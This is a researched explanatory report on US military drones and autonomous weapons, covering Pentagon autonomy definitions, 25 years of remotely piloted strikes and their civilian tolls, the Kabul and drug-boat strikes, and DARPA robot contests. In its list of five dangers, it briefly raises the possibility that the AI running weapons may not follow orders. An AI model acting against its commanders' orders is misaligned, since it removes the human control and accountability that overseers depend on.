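# US Military Drones and Autonomous Robots, and the Risks They Pose to Humanity

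## What drones, military robots and autonomous weapons are

In 2001 the United States military had a few armed drones, all of them Predators, slow propeller-driven aircraft that crews flew by remote control. It now plans for millions of drones, most of them small and cheap. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense) gave its autonomous warfare group $225 million when it set the group up in late 2025, then asked for roughly $54 billion for fiscal year 2027, about 240 times as much, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. On 30 September 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth announced a separate military command for such weapons, according to The Straits Times article *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

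A drone is an aircraft, boat or ground vehicle with no person aboard. Some drones return after a mission, while one-way attack drones fly into their targets and explode. "Military robot" is a looser term that includes drones and also machines mounted on something else, such as a ship's gun that can find and shoot down missiles by itself. In either case, a person or software may pick the target. A pilot may control a drone for its whole flight, or software may take over at launch, and the two aircraft can look identical.

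### The steps of an attack

Soldiers call the sequence of steps in an attack the "kill chain". According to the magazine Outlook India, Ukraine's defense ministry describes it as running from finding and tracking a target to choosing a means of attack and assessing the result. It can be divided more finely into six steps: find, identify, track, decide, strike and assess.

With little software, even a small attack takes several people. According to CSIS, an attack with one first-person-view drone in Ukraine takes three to six. A pilot steers the small aircraft using video from its onboard camera, an operator watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the explosive, and a commander decides whether to attack.

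Finding means noticing that something is there. A person does this by watching video, for hours if necessary, while software pools more sources than any crew could watch. Delta, the Ukrainian army's battlefield software, draws on reconnaissance drones, commercial satellites, acoustic detectors and reports that civilians send through a chatbot.

Identifying a target involves working out what an object is and whether it can lawfully be attacked. Software can answer a narrow version of the first question. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor whose former Pentagon office rewrote the US policy on autonomous weapons, explained the method in a March 2026 interview with Jordan Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. Engineers train an algorithm on pictures of something specific, such as Russian tanks, and load it onto a drone. The drone flies to an area, switches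 on its sensor and checks images until it finds a match, which it attacks. A match shows that the object resembles a tank, but not whether the crew is trying to surrender or who is standing next to it.

Tracking means following the target as it moves. A pilot does this over a radio link that carries video from the drone and commands back to it. This link is the weak point of nearly every drone in use, because jamming, hills, distance or the curve of the Earth can cut it. Most drones then crash or drift off course. Software that locks onto the target's image can follow it without a link, which is the main military reason for using it.

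At the deciding step, a commander must make the legal judgments of whether the target is a military one and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Software can rank targets, propose a weapon for each and calculate when to fire, while leaving the judgment to a person. It can also take over the step completely. If an operator switches on a weapon that attacks whatever fits a stored profile, a match with the profile replaces a person's decision to attack that target. The operator may not know what the weapon will hit, or when, and civilians may walk into the area after it is switched on.

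A pilot can steer a drone all the way to its target, or terminal guidance software can fly the last stretch, often after the radio link is lost. Ukraine's newest interceptor drones use terminal guidance against the Shahed one-way attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. According to Ukraine's defense ministry, an operator selects the incoming drone and orders the attack, and the interceptor then carries it out on its own.

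Assessing means finding out what the weapon hit. Usually someone studies footage from another aircraft, since a one-way drone destroys its own camera when it strikes. Software can help sort the footage and compare many missions, and CSIS wants the US military to do this systematically so that soldiers learn where an autonomous system fails. If a weapon attacks out of radio contact, nobody can learn what its software selected until this step.

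### Who picks the target

The Pentagon classifies weapons by who selects the target, and how sophisticated the machine is hardly matters. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense policy known as Directive 3000.09, sets out the definitions. In June 2026, the White House told the Pentagon to update the policy within 90 days.

A person steers a remotely piloted drone from a distance and decides when to fire. The crew of the MQ-9 Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, sits in a ground station, watches the video and releases the weapon. Software may hold the aircraft on course, but it plays no part in choosing targets. "Remotely piloted" describes the steering and is not one of the Pentagon's three levels of autonomy, which describe the weapon. A remotely piloted aircraft can carry a missile that homes in by itself, and that missile has its own level.

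A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that a person has selected. One example is the Switchblade 600, a one-way attack drone from the US company AeroVironment. According to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article on the law and policy site Just Security, earlier versions could keep chasing a selected target after losing the link, but operators flew them most of the way and gave up control only for the final dive. A weapon is still semi-autonomous if its software searches for, identifies and tracks possible targets, points them out to the operator, puts the chosen ones in order, times the shot and guides the weapon in, as long as an operator chooses the targets.

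Much then depends on what counts as choosing a target. The Pentagon lets an operator select a group, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a class, such as every tank of a certain model. Just Security describes a case that this rule does not settle. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. It is also unclear whether the commander who approved the formation as a target is responsible if those attacks violate the law of war.

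An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator once someone has activated it. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that a person can stop before it does unacceptable damage. The US Navy has had one since 1980, the Phalanx, a large rapid-fire gun that protects ships against missiles and aircraft. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025), a person normally controls the Phalanx directly. When more threats come in than a person can follow, the operator switches it to an automatic mode, and the gun picks targets and fires on its own. Navy ships have relied on it in the Red Sea against missiles from the Houthis, the Yemeni armed movement.

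It is harder to name an American autonomous weapon that attacks without human supervision. Just Security knew of no report that the US military was using an offensive one, and of no Pentagon statement ruling it out. The nearest public example is probably the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril that can complete a whole mission by itself. Anduril has advertised it as a weapon supervised by an operator. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target, so the military appears to use it as a semi-autonomous weapon in practice.

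Other countries offer clearer but still disputed cases. Israel's Harpy has been able to search for and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia's V2U drone, in use since February 2025, can find, select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS's paper is less clear about the V2U. It states that nobody has yet fielded full autonomy aboard a drone and that Russia has come closest, but a few pages later it states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

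### Why the "loop" does not fit these categories

Most public discussion instead refers to a human "in the loop" (a person approves each attack), "on the loop" (a person watches and can intervene) or "out of the loop" (nobody does either). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, treats these as other names for semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapons, respectively.

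The "loop" terms are poor translations of the Pentagon's categories, as an ordinary missile from the 1980s shows. A pilot who believes there is an enemy radar ahead launches the missile, which flies some distance, switches on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises the missile after launch or can call it back, even if, as Horowitz points out, the radar turns out to be on top of a school. The Pentagon still counts such "fire and forget" weapons as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target beforehand. In the loop terms, a human is therefore "in the loop" even though nobody can influence the missile once it is launched.

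"On the loop" is misleading in a different way, because it suggests a watchful person with time to act. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that this kind of supervision collapses in combat. Decisions come too fast, and people tend to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias. The criticism is fair at least as it applies to the name, since the Pentagon's category depends on whether the designers gave the operator a way to stop the weapon, not on whether an operator under fire would use it in time.

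The phrase "human in the loop" has also caused confusion within the military about its own rules. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defenses against drones, said that Pentagon policy required a human somewhere in the decision cycle to authorize an attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* replied that he "is simply wrong". Directive 3000.09 does not contain the phrase, and Horowitz writes that his office left it out on purpose. The Pentagon instead requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a commander can meet that standard by studying the area, deciding that the weapon suits it and sending the weapon in, after which it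 may operate autonomously. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the United States promised in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use them.

Critics of the phrase disagree about what should replace it. Horowitz wants officials to talk about human judgment and responsibility. DiNapoli (2026), in the law article *The End of the Loop*, argues for "meaningful human control", the wording that campaigners against "killer robots" use. Successive US governments have opposed it, arguing that many guided and unguided weapons already in service would fail the test. The radar-seeking missile would fail it, and much of the disagreement is about whether that is an argument against the test or against the missile.

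### How one drone changes category

The categories depend on who selects the target, so the same airframe can fall into more than one. The US Air Force is developing collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside a piloted fighter whose pilot decides when to use force. Horowitz imagines a second generation in a war zone, with updated software and orders to attack enemy bombers. A commander has approved the mission, but the aircraft identify the bombers and launch the missiles on their own. The new software and orders would make a semi-autonomous weapon autonomous.

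Pentagon policy requires a weapon that gains autonomous capabilities to pass a review process, Horowitz told reporters (Defense One, 2023). A weapon with both a semi-autonomous and an autonomous mode counts as autonomous. But the classification depends partly on intention. A weapon stays semi-autonomous if the Pentagon does not intend it to work autonomously in any of its modes. That seems to be how a drone like the Altius can count as semi-autonomous even though it is able to do the whole job itself, because its users have chosen to keep the final decision.

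Outsiders cannot directly inspect whether a person or software selected a target. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, in southern Ukraine. According to Outlook India, a *New York Times* investigation reported that operators had directed the drone to the gas station and that software had then picked the exact target, probably the propane tanks. Ukrainian specialists had the wreckage, including a small Nvidia computer, but could say only that the software appeared to select targets by sight. Russia has not confirmed this account. Even if the facts were agreed, the case would be hard to classify, because sending a drone to a gas station is arguably selecting a target and arguably only selecting a place.

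CSIS also notes that the choice of target may not happen aboard the drone. Command software can already combine sensor feeds and assign targets to many drones. If it did so without a person's approval, every drone could be a simple machine that flies where a computer sends it, and no human would have selected the targets. CSIS therefore wants the Pentagon to count the command software as an autonomous weapon too.

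### Five dangers

Five dangers come up repeatedly in arguments about these forces. Wars may become easier to start, because a government that sends machines does not have to risk its own soldiers' lives. Automated forces may escalate a crisis by accident, reacting to each other or to a false alarm before any person can intervene. Killing may become so cheap that a small group with enough drones could do what once took an army. Power may concentrate in a few hands, because a ruler with robot forces depends less on soldiers, who can refuse orders. Finally, the AI that runs the weapons may not follow orders. Horowitz rates this danger low for American drone swarms and worries more about senior leaders trusting AI advice too much.

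## Drone strikes with remote pilots, 2001 to 2026

Remotely piloted aircraft were the first machines that critics warned would make wars easier to start, and there is now a 25-year record to check that warning against. The record starts with the Predator. In the 1990s, the US military used it only for surveillance, over Bosnia, Kosovo and Iraq. It weighed less than an economy car, cruised at about 80 knots and sent live video of the ground to commanders.

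### How the Air Force armed the Predator

According to *Predator's Big Safari* (Whittle, 2011), commanders in Italy during the 1999 Kosovo war could see a Serbian tank on the Predator's video, but they could guide a pilot to it only by describing the terrain and buildings nearby. The Air Force hurriedly added a laser that could mark targets for other aircraft. In June 2000, General John Jumper, the head of its Air Combat Command, told engineers to put a missile on the Predator itself.

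They chose the Hellfire, a 100-pound antitank missile that Army helicopters carried, because factories had already built thousands of them. The engineers had to work out whether the rocket's blast would knock the light aircraft out of the sky, strengthen the wings, and rewrite the missile's software for launches from about 15,000 feet instead of 2,000. A treaty caused a longer delay. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union had banned a class of ground-launched cruise missiles, and Pentagon reviewers did not decide until December 2000 that an armed Predator was not one. Until then the team could not attach a missile to a complete aircraft, so the engineers took the wings off, propped them on sawhorses and tested their wiring.

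The White House and the CIA wanted to use armed Predators against Osama bin Laden. In September 2000, unarmed Predators over Afghanistan twice filmed a man whom analysts believed to be him, but the second time no submarine was in position to launch cruise missiles. The crew of an armed Predator could attack someone as soon as they found him.

A Predator fired its first live missile in flight in February 2001. Tests that spring showed that the Hellfire, an antitank missile, was poorly suited to killing people inside buildings. When the test team fired one at an adobe building with plywood figures inside, it went through the wall and into the ground, so anyone not very close to it would probably have survived. The team began asking the Army whether it could modify the missile to throw more fragments.

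The first strike came on 7 October 2001, the opening night of the war in Afghanistan. A crew in a ground station in the parking lot of CIA headquarters in Virginia followed Mullah Omar, the Taliban's leader, to a compound outside Kandahar. The drone's missile destroyed a vehicle and killed a couple of men who officials believed were his bodyguards, but Omar escaped.

### Choosing targets away from the war zones

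In Afghanistan, and later in Iraq and Syria, armed drones worked alongside troops and crewed aircraft in open wars. The more disputed strikes took place outside those wars. The CIA used a Predator to kill a group of al-Qaeda suspects in Yemen in 2002 and began a long campaign in Pakistan in 2004. Strikes in Somalia followed. *Obama's covert drone war in numbers* (2017) reports ten times more of these strikes under President Barack Obama than under George W. Bush. It was published by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a nonprofit newsroom in London that kept one of the main independent counts.

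In some strikes, officials targeted a particular person on a list. In others, which became known as signature strikes, the people watching the video did not know who was on the screen. They fired because the behavior they saw fitted a pattern, or signature, that analysts associated with militants, such as armed men gathering at a compound that fighters used. The crew applied a profile by eye, much as an autonomous weapon would with software, and in both cases people who are not fighters can fit the pattern. In Pakistan's border districts, where many strikes took place, plenty of ordinary men carried rifles and met in groups.

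Critics often cite a March 2011 strike that, according to Reprieve, a legal charity that campaigns against the drone program, killed dozens of tribal elders who had met to settle a dispute over a chromite mine. American officials said at the time that the men were militants. Reprieve also cites later news reports that the CIA had fired in retaliation for a quarrel with Pakistan over a CIA contractor who had shot two people dead in Lahore. If those reports were right, the choice of target had little to do with patterns of behavior.

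Later in 2011 John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, claimed that drones had killed no civilians for almost a year. Reprieve notes that, according to leaked documents, the CIA itself had recorded at least one civilian death that April. The Bureau found at least 45 over the period. In May 2013 Obama announced a stricter standard for strikes outside war zones, requiring "near-certainty" that no civilian would die. The standard left open whom officials should count as a civilian, and this question became the center of the dispute over the number of civilian deaths.

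### Two counts of the dead

In July 2016, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published the government's own figures. Its *Summary of U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016) covers every country except Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria from January 2009 to the end of 2015. It reports 473 strikes that killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants.

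The Bureau's count of civilian deaths was about six times the Obama administration's. Airwars' *Obama drone casualty numbers a fraction of those recorded by the Bureau* (2016), an archived copy of the Bureau's response, gives the Bureau's range as 380 to 801 and calls the two minimum totals for all deaths "strikingly similar". A second copy, on the website of CRSS, a Pakistani research center, gives the Bureau's minimum total as 2,753. Purkiss (2017) reported for the Bureau that the two sides' figures were closer for 2016.

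| | US government | Bureau |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed, 2009 to 2015 | 64 to 116 | 380 to 801 |
| Everyone killed, 2009 to 2015, lowest estimate | 2,436 | 2,753 |
| Strikes in 2016 | 53 | 49 |
| Civilians killed in 2016 | 1 | 4 to 6 |

Officials used secret intelligence and say they also considered credible reports from the press and from aid and rights groups. The Bureau's reporters used local and international news, leaked documents, court papers and their own field investigations. Other groups did similar work, and ODNI acknowledged that outside estimates ran from more than 200 to slightly more than 900, according to KPBS (2016).

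The two counts are hard to compare. The 473 strikes include special forces raids and attacks by crewed aircraft, as the Long War Journal's *US government releases data on 'counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities'* (2016) points out. ODNI also gave one total for all countries, while the Bureau broke its figures down by country. An opinion piece on AlterNet (2016) quotes the breakdown from the journalist Chris Woods: about 256 civilians in Pakistan, 124 in Yemen and fewer than 10 in Somalia. Without a matching official breakdown, outsiders could not identify the attacks on which the two sides disagreed.

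Critics had long suspected officials of treating any man of fighting age near a target as a combatant. ODNI rejected at least the crudest version of that practice by including in its non-combatant range people whom officials had too little evidence to call combatants. But officials still decided how much evidence was enough, and after a signature strike they might have had little evidence beyond the behavior that had led them to fire.

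The similar totals fit two explanations equally well. Both sides may have agreed on how many people died and disagreed only about who they were, or the government may have left roughly 300 dead civilians out of its count altogether. The Bureau's minimum total is 317 higher than the government's, and its minimum for civilians is 316 higher. Even the government's highest possible total, 2,697, is lower than the Bureau's lowest. These differences only hint at an omission, because minimums from two different methods can't be subtracted precisely.

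The December 2009 American missile strike on the settlement of al-Majalah in Yemen gives a better test. An inquiry by Yemen's government found that it killed 14 al-Qaeda fighters and 41 civilians, mostly Bedouin families. Over two-thirds of the civilian dead were women and children. A Human Rights Watch researcher investigated and found the same toll. The weapons were cruise missiles, but the strike falls within the period and places that ODNI covered. Citing her work, the national security blog emptywheel (2016) points out that if the US government's minimum of 64 civilian deaths included those she had investigated in person, only seven would be left for the rest of Yemen and everywhere else over seven years. That is very hard to believe. Either officials rejected her findings or they left the cases out, and the US government had never publicly acknowledged the killings at al-Majalah. The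 official range is therefore probably too low, but the Bureau's upper figure isn't necessarily right, since it rests partly on news reports from places that few reporters could reach.

An executive order released with the figures required a new report every year. The next report, in January 2017, brought the total since 2009 to 526 strikes, according to The Independent. The Trump administration then missed the May deadline for its first report while it was increasing strikes, according to Airwars. Trump dropped the requirement in 2019, and the official figures cover strikes only through 2016.

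### The Kabul strike of August 2021

The best-documented mistake of the program happened on 29 August 2021, at the end of the Afghan war. Three days earlier, an Islamic State suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and more than 170 Afghans at Kabul's airport, and commanders expected another attack. The mistake can be traced through the six steps of an attack.

According to Overt Defense's *No Disciplinary Measures Recommended Over Mistaken Kabul Drone Strike* (2021), the search began with intelligence reports suggesting that a Toyota Corolla had links to the Islamic State's Afghan branch. Analysts mistook Zemari Ahmadi's white Corolla for the suspect car. Ahmadi worked for an American aid group and had applied to move to the United States. Software trained to recognize white Corollas would have made the same match.

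A strike team in Qatar tracked Ahmadi as he drove around Kabul, according to Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*. The team had clear video for hours but had to infer the reasons for what he did. Because they already expected a bomb, they mistook the water containers he loaded into the car for explosives.

A commander on the ground in Kabul decided to launch the strike, treating it as self-defense against an imminent attack, according to Coffee or Die's *'Evidence of a Child' Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. A child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general who reviewed the strike, told reporters that analysts could easily have missed the child, The Washington Times (2021) reported. The missile hit the car it was aimed at and killed Ahmadi and nine others, seven of them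 children. CIVIC (2021), a group that works to protect civilians in war, lists three of his sons and a two-year-old named Hayat among the dead.

The Pentagon also got the last step, assessment, wrong. It announced that it had stopped an attack, but journalists who visited the house "quickly contradicted" the official account (The Intercept, 2021). The Pentagon took more than two weeks to admit the mistake.

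Said's team interviewed 29 people. He blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Said found no crime, and in Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) he describes a breakdown of the whole process, involving many people. The Pentagon kept the full report secret.

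Said also warned against drawing wider lessons from a rushed strike in a dangerous week, arguing that most strikes by distant teams allow far more time for planning. The July 2022 drone strike that killed the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri on a balcony in Kabul gives this some support. It followed months of preparation, and American officials said that nobody else died. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* counters that Said's own account raises questions about the methods behind the entire program. The Intercept likewise says the evidence behind such strikes is often "razor thin". Neither side can give an error rate. The earlier Kabul mistake came to light because reporters could drive to the house and talk to the family, which nobody could do quickly after most strikes in the mountains of Pakistan or Yemen.

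### The strikes on boats

Strikes in Pakistan had stopped by the end of 2018 and the Afghan war ended in 2021, but the US military kept striking armed groups in Somalia. On 2 September 2025 the Trump administration began a different kind of campaign by destroying a speedboat from Venezuela that it accused of smuggling drugs. Doherty (2025), in *Timeline of US Strikes Against Alleged Drug Boats*, calls the campaign an aggressive escalation in US drug policy. In the latest known strike, on 30 November 2026, the military blew up a boat in the Caribbean and killed six people. By then the campaign had killed at least 249 people and destroyed at least 81 vessels, according to a CNN count in Scripps News' *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249*. Military officials say no American service member has been harmed.

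It is unclear how many of these strikes drones carried out. In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, fishermen from Ecuador allege that two armed drones from an American vessel hit their boat in March. According to Freedom Bunker's *Boat Strikes Are Back* (2026), two of the 17 crew suffered severe burns, and Ecuador's navy had searched the boat hours earlier and found nothing illegal. The families of two Trinidadian men killed in an October 2025 strike are also suing, for wrongful death.

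The legal dispute depends on whether the United States is at war with drug cartels. In an armed conflict, soldiers may kill enemy fighters on sight. Otherwise, police rules apply, and officers may kill only to stop an immediate threat to life. The administration has told Congress that the country is in an "armed conflict" with the cartels and that the dead were "unlawful combatants", and it relies on a secret Justice Department finding. Some members of Congress and human rights groups reply that smuggling is a crime for courts to punish, as courts did when American crews stopped such boats and arrested the people aboard. Ben Saul, a UN special rapporteur, concluded in September 2026 that the strikes were unlawful and could plausibly amount to crimes against humanity.

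The administration has also not released any evidence that the boats carried drugs or that the people aboard belonged to cartels, and evidence at the scene sinks. Outsiders therefore have less to go on than they did with the strikes in Pakistan, where the government at least published a total and reporters could sometimes find witnesses.

The first strike is hard to defend even on the administration's own theory. Two men survived it and were trying to climb back onto the wreck when the military fired again, according to a source in CBS News' *U.S. military blows up alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean Sea*. The law of war forbids attacks on shipwrecked people who have stopped fighting. The Pentagon and several Republicans in Congress say the two men may not have stopped fighting.

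### Does sparing soldiers make war easier to start?

The argument that drones lower the threshold for war is based on casualty aversion, the public's dislike of losing its own troops. Voters punish leaders for wars with many casualties, so leaders in democracies hesitate to start them. According to the argument, that hesitation disappears if drones keep troops out of danger.

Walsh and Schulzke (2015), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, tested the part about the public. They recruited more than 3,000 Americans online and showed each one of 12 invented news stories about a planned attack in Yemen. The stories varied the method (drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops) and the aim (fighting terrorists, stopping mass killing, protecting oil shipments from a hostile state or saving a friendly government from its domestic enemies). Because the stories were assigned at random, any difference in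 average approval should come from the stories.

Readers backed drone strikes more than ground troops for all four aims. They also preferred drones to piloted aircraft, except in the story about mass killing. But the differences were small, about as large as the gap in support between men and women. Replacing drones with troops lowered the average response slightly, from just below "somewhat approve" toward "somewhat disapprove". Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones could tip a closely divided public but would not win over the public for an unpopular war.

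Even that modest effect may be partly an artifact. Readers who learn that the government has chosen drones may guess something about the conflict, such as that ground troops would face unusual danger there, and readers of the two versions would then be judging different wars. McDonald and Walsh, who had also worked on the original study, removed that clue in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (2020) by telling readers that the weather had determined the choice of method. In three new experiments, support for drones and for ground troops no longer differed.

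These experiments are weak evidence of how leaders behave, because leaders often act without asking the public. The record of actual strikes is more worrying. Before 2001, a president who wanted bin Laden dead needed a submarine in the right place at the right moment. Armed Predators removed that need, and strikes in countries where the United States was not openly at war became routine. Walsh and Schulzke quote David Dunn, a scholar of international politics, who wrote that it had become "easier to kill suspected terrorists than to arrest them". Something very similar has since happened at sea, where the administration chose to kill suspects although the navy and coast guard already had a working way to arrest them.

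Still, the record doesn't separate the effect of drones from other causes. Strikes in Pakistan grew while al-Qaeda was sheltering there, and Obama might have used other weapons against it. Smugglers' speedboats are no danger to piloted jets, so the boat campaign could have gone ahead without drones. The record does show that leaders use force more freely when they expect no losses, whatever the aircraft. Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun, whose argument Walsh and Schulzke also review, suggest that drones could make small wars more likely and big ones less likely, since a limited strike is less likely to provoke a wider fight than a clash between soldiers. The campaign in Pakistan fits that idea, as it lasted more than a decade without becoming a war with Pakistan.

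Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, extend the claim to machines that need no pilot. They argue that even if autonomous weapons kill no more civilians than soldiers do, a strong country that can invade a weak one with machines will face less anger at home. The weak country, unable to inflict casualties on an army of machines, may turn to terrorism instead. Rival powers would also get into more small clashes, which could then grow. They expect better weapons to make these problems worse, and want governments to keep a significant number of their own soldiers on any battlefield where such weapons are used. They base their argument on earlier literature and do not test the claim.

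Walsh and Schulzke were right that autonomy would change little for a Reaper, whose crew is already safe thousands of miles away, but their argument is much less convincing for ground war. Drones can kill a man in a car, but they cannot hold a town or search its houses, which are the jobs in which armies lose people. If machines learn to do these jobs, a government could attempt whole invasions while keeping its own soldiers out of danger, as it now can only with air strikes. The 25-year record contains no evidence about such invasions because no country has yet had such a force.

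Defenders reply that drones replaced something worse. The philosopher Bradley Strawser argues that a military has a duty to spare its soldiers needless risk. He and others add that a crew in no danger never has to shoot first, so commanders can forbid it to fire whenever civilians might be near. The casualty figures partly support this argument. Based on the lowest estimates of civilian and total deaths, about one in forty people killed from 2009 to 2015 was a civilian by the government's count, and about one in seven by the Bureau's. But the argument can fail, as it did in Kabul, where the crew was safe but the commander was trying to protect troops at the airport and so was under pressure to shoot first.

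Whether drones saved lives overall depends on what would have happened without them. In Pakistan, the alternative might have been American ground raids, an offensive by the Pakistani army or no action at all, and the answer differs for each. The boat strikes are easier to judge because we know what they replaced. American crews used to stop and board the boats, and the people on board lived to stand trial.

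## Government robot competitions, 2004 to 2026

In October 2000, a year before the first Predator strike, Congress set a goal that one-third of the military's deep-strike aircraft be uncrewed by 2010, and one-third of its ground combat vehicles by 2015. The goal was part of *Public Law 106–398*, the defense act for fiscal year 2001. Remotely piloted machines counted toward it, so the military could have met it without any autonomy.

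The act's definitions made the goal narrower than it sounds. The deep-strike fleet meant the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft plus at least 30 new uncrewed aircraft that could get past working air defenses. Ground combat vehicles meant only those the Army bought through the Future Combat System, its plan for a family of new crewed and uncrewed vehicles.

The military missed both targets. The Air Force and Navy ended their joint program for uncrewed stealth strike aircraft in 2006, and in 2010 every aircraft in the deep-strike fleet still had a pilot. Predators and Reapers did not count, because they are slow and easy to shoot down. The ground programs were repeatedly delayed or cancelled, according to a timeline from Congress's audit office, the GAO. The Army put off a heavy armed robot in 2007. In 2009 it cancelled two more robots, one for carrying supplies and one for clearing mines, together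 with nine types of crewed vehicle. It planned a replacement robot in 2010 and cancelled it in 2011, along with the navigation system meant to steer all these machines. The target called for a third of the Future Combat System fleet to be uncrewed by 2015, but by then there was no such fleet.

Heidi Shyu, the Army's head of acquisition, called the ground target "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and too technically difficult, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says*. The Army did send thousands of smaller ground robots to Afghanistan, where soldiers used them against roadside bombs, and it lost about 800 of them in combat, according to Shephard Media's *AUVSI 2015*. Its later plan for a robotic combat vehicle was more modest than the goal set in 2000. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV)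 Program* (2025) describes robots that operators steer from crewed vehicles nearby, and a hope that AI might one day let one person control several.

### Paying for results

The goal led to a series of contests. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, decided that a prize would be the quickest and most cost-effective way to speed up work on ground vehicles, according to its *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004).

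In a prize contest, a government agency announces a task and a prize, lets many teams try, and pays only for success. Under an ordinary research contract, it chooses a few firms based on their proposals and pays their costs whether or not the machine works. A contest leaves the teams to pay for failed designs and lets the agency compare dozens of designs on the same course. In 2004 DARPA also barred teams from using federal money, so they had to find sponsors or pay for their vehicles themselves.

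Competitions are cheap for the government. DARPA spent about $7.8 million running its 2005 race, plus a $2 million prize, according to its report to Congress (DARPA, 2006). In return, it got the work of 43 semifinalist teams with more than 1,000 members, many of whom worked in their own time. But competitions suit only tasks that judges can measure, such as crossing a finish line, and a win is little evidence of how a robot will handle anything the course did not test.

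### Two races across the desert

DARPA held the first Grand Challenge in the Mojave Desert on 13 March 2004. It offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle drove itself 142 miles in the shortest time under 10 hours. Of 106 applicants, 15 qualified, but none got further than 7.4 miles, so DARPA did not award the prize. The best vehicle, from Carnegie Mellon University, left the road on a mountain switchback and got stuck on a bank of earth. Another stopped at a rock the size of a football. A third flipped over at its first right-angle turn, and a vehicle built by high school students hit a wall in the starting area.

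DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race on 8 October 2005, over 132 miles. 195 teams applied and 23 started. Five vehicles finished, four of them inside the time limit, and 22 of the 23 went farther than any vehicle had the year before. Stanford University's Stanley, a modified Volkswagen, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, at an average of 19.1 miles per hour.

The vehicles had improved mainly because their software had. DARPA noted that every vehicle in the race was mechanically able to finish. Stanley carried five laser range finders, a radar and a color camera on its roof, and its computers combined the readings into a map of where it was safe to drive. The lasers measured the shape of the ground nearby, and the software used those measurements to identify safe ground. It continually learned what safe ground looked like in the camera images as the terrain changed, so it could recognize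 safe ground beyond the lasers' range.

DARPA told Congress that the race demonstrated "conclusively" that autonomous vehicles could cross rugged terrain at militarily useful speeds and distances. That was true under conditions like those of the race. Each team received the route two hours before the start, so no vehicle had to plan its own. The area was closed to the public, and DARPA staff followed every vehicle with a remote stop switch. DARPA acknowledged that driving near soldiers in a town would be much harder.

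### Traffic

DARPA's Urban Challenge of November 2007 tested part of that harder problem by putting 11 robot vehicles at once on the streets of a closed air base in Victorville, California, alongside human-driven cars. The robots had to merge, overtake, park and take their turn at intersections on a 60-mile course. About 150 officials judged them using the California driver's handbook, according to Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007), and a car that ran stop signs could lose to a slower one.

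Six of the 11 teams finished. Carnegie Mellon's Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe, won $2 million, Stanford's Junior won $1 million and Virginia Tech's Odin won $500,000. MIT Technology Review (2007) reported that Junior crossed the line first, while DARPA says Boss did. The judges based the result on driving as well as time.

DARPA says its 2007 Urban Challenge proved to the world that autonomous city driving could work, but Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA Urban Challenge 2007* describes robot traffic jams, a collision between two robots, and a robot truck that nearly drove into a building. The course had no pedestrians, and driverless cars did not carry paying passengers on public streets until roughly a decade later.

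### Robots for disasters

DARPA's next large contest, the Robotics Challenge, had no obvious connection to combat. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, radiation kept workers at the Fukushima nuclear plant from doing simple jobs, such as opening valves, that might have limited the accident. DARPA wanted robots that could enter buildings and use tools made for people. Besides offering prizes, it funded some of the teams and lent several of them Atlas, a humanoid robot that it had hired Boston Dynamics to build.

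At the finals in Pomona, California, in June 2015, 23 teams had an hour each to get a robot through eight tasks. The robot had to drive a small vehicle, climb out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. Operators sat out of sight, and DARPA interrupted their radio link so that the robots had to do parts of the work alone.
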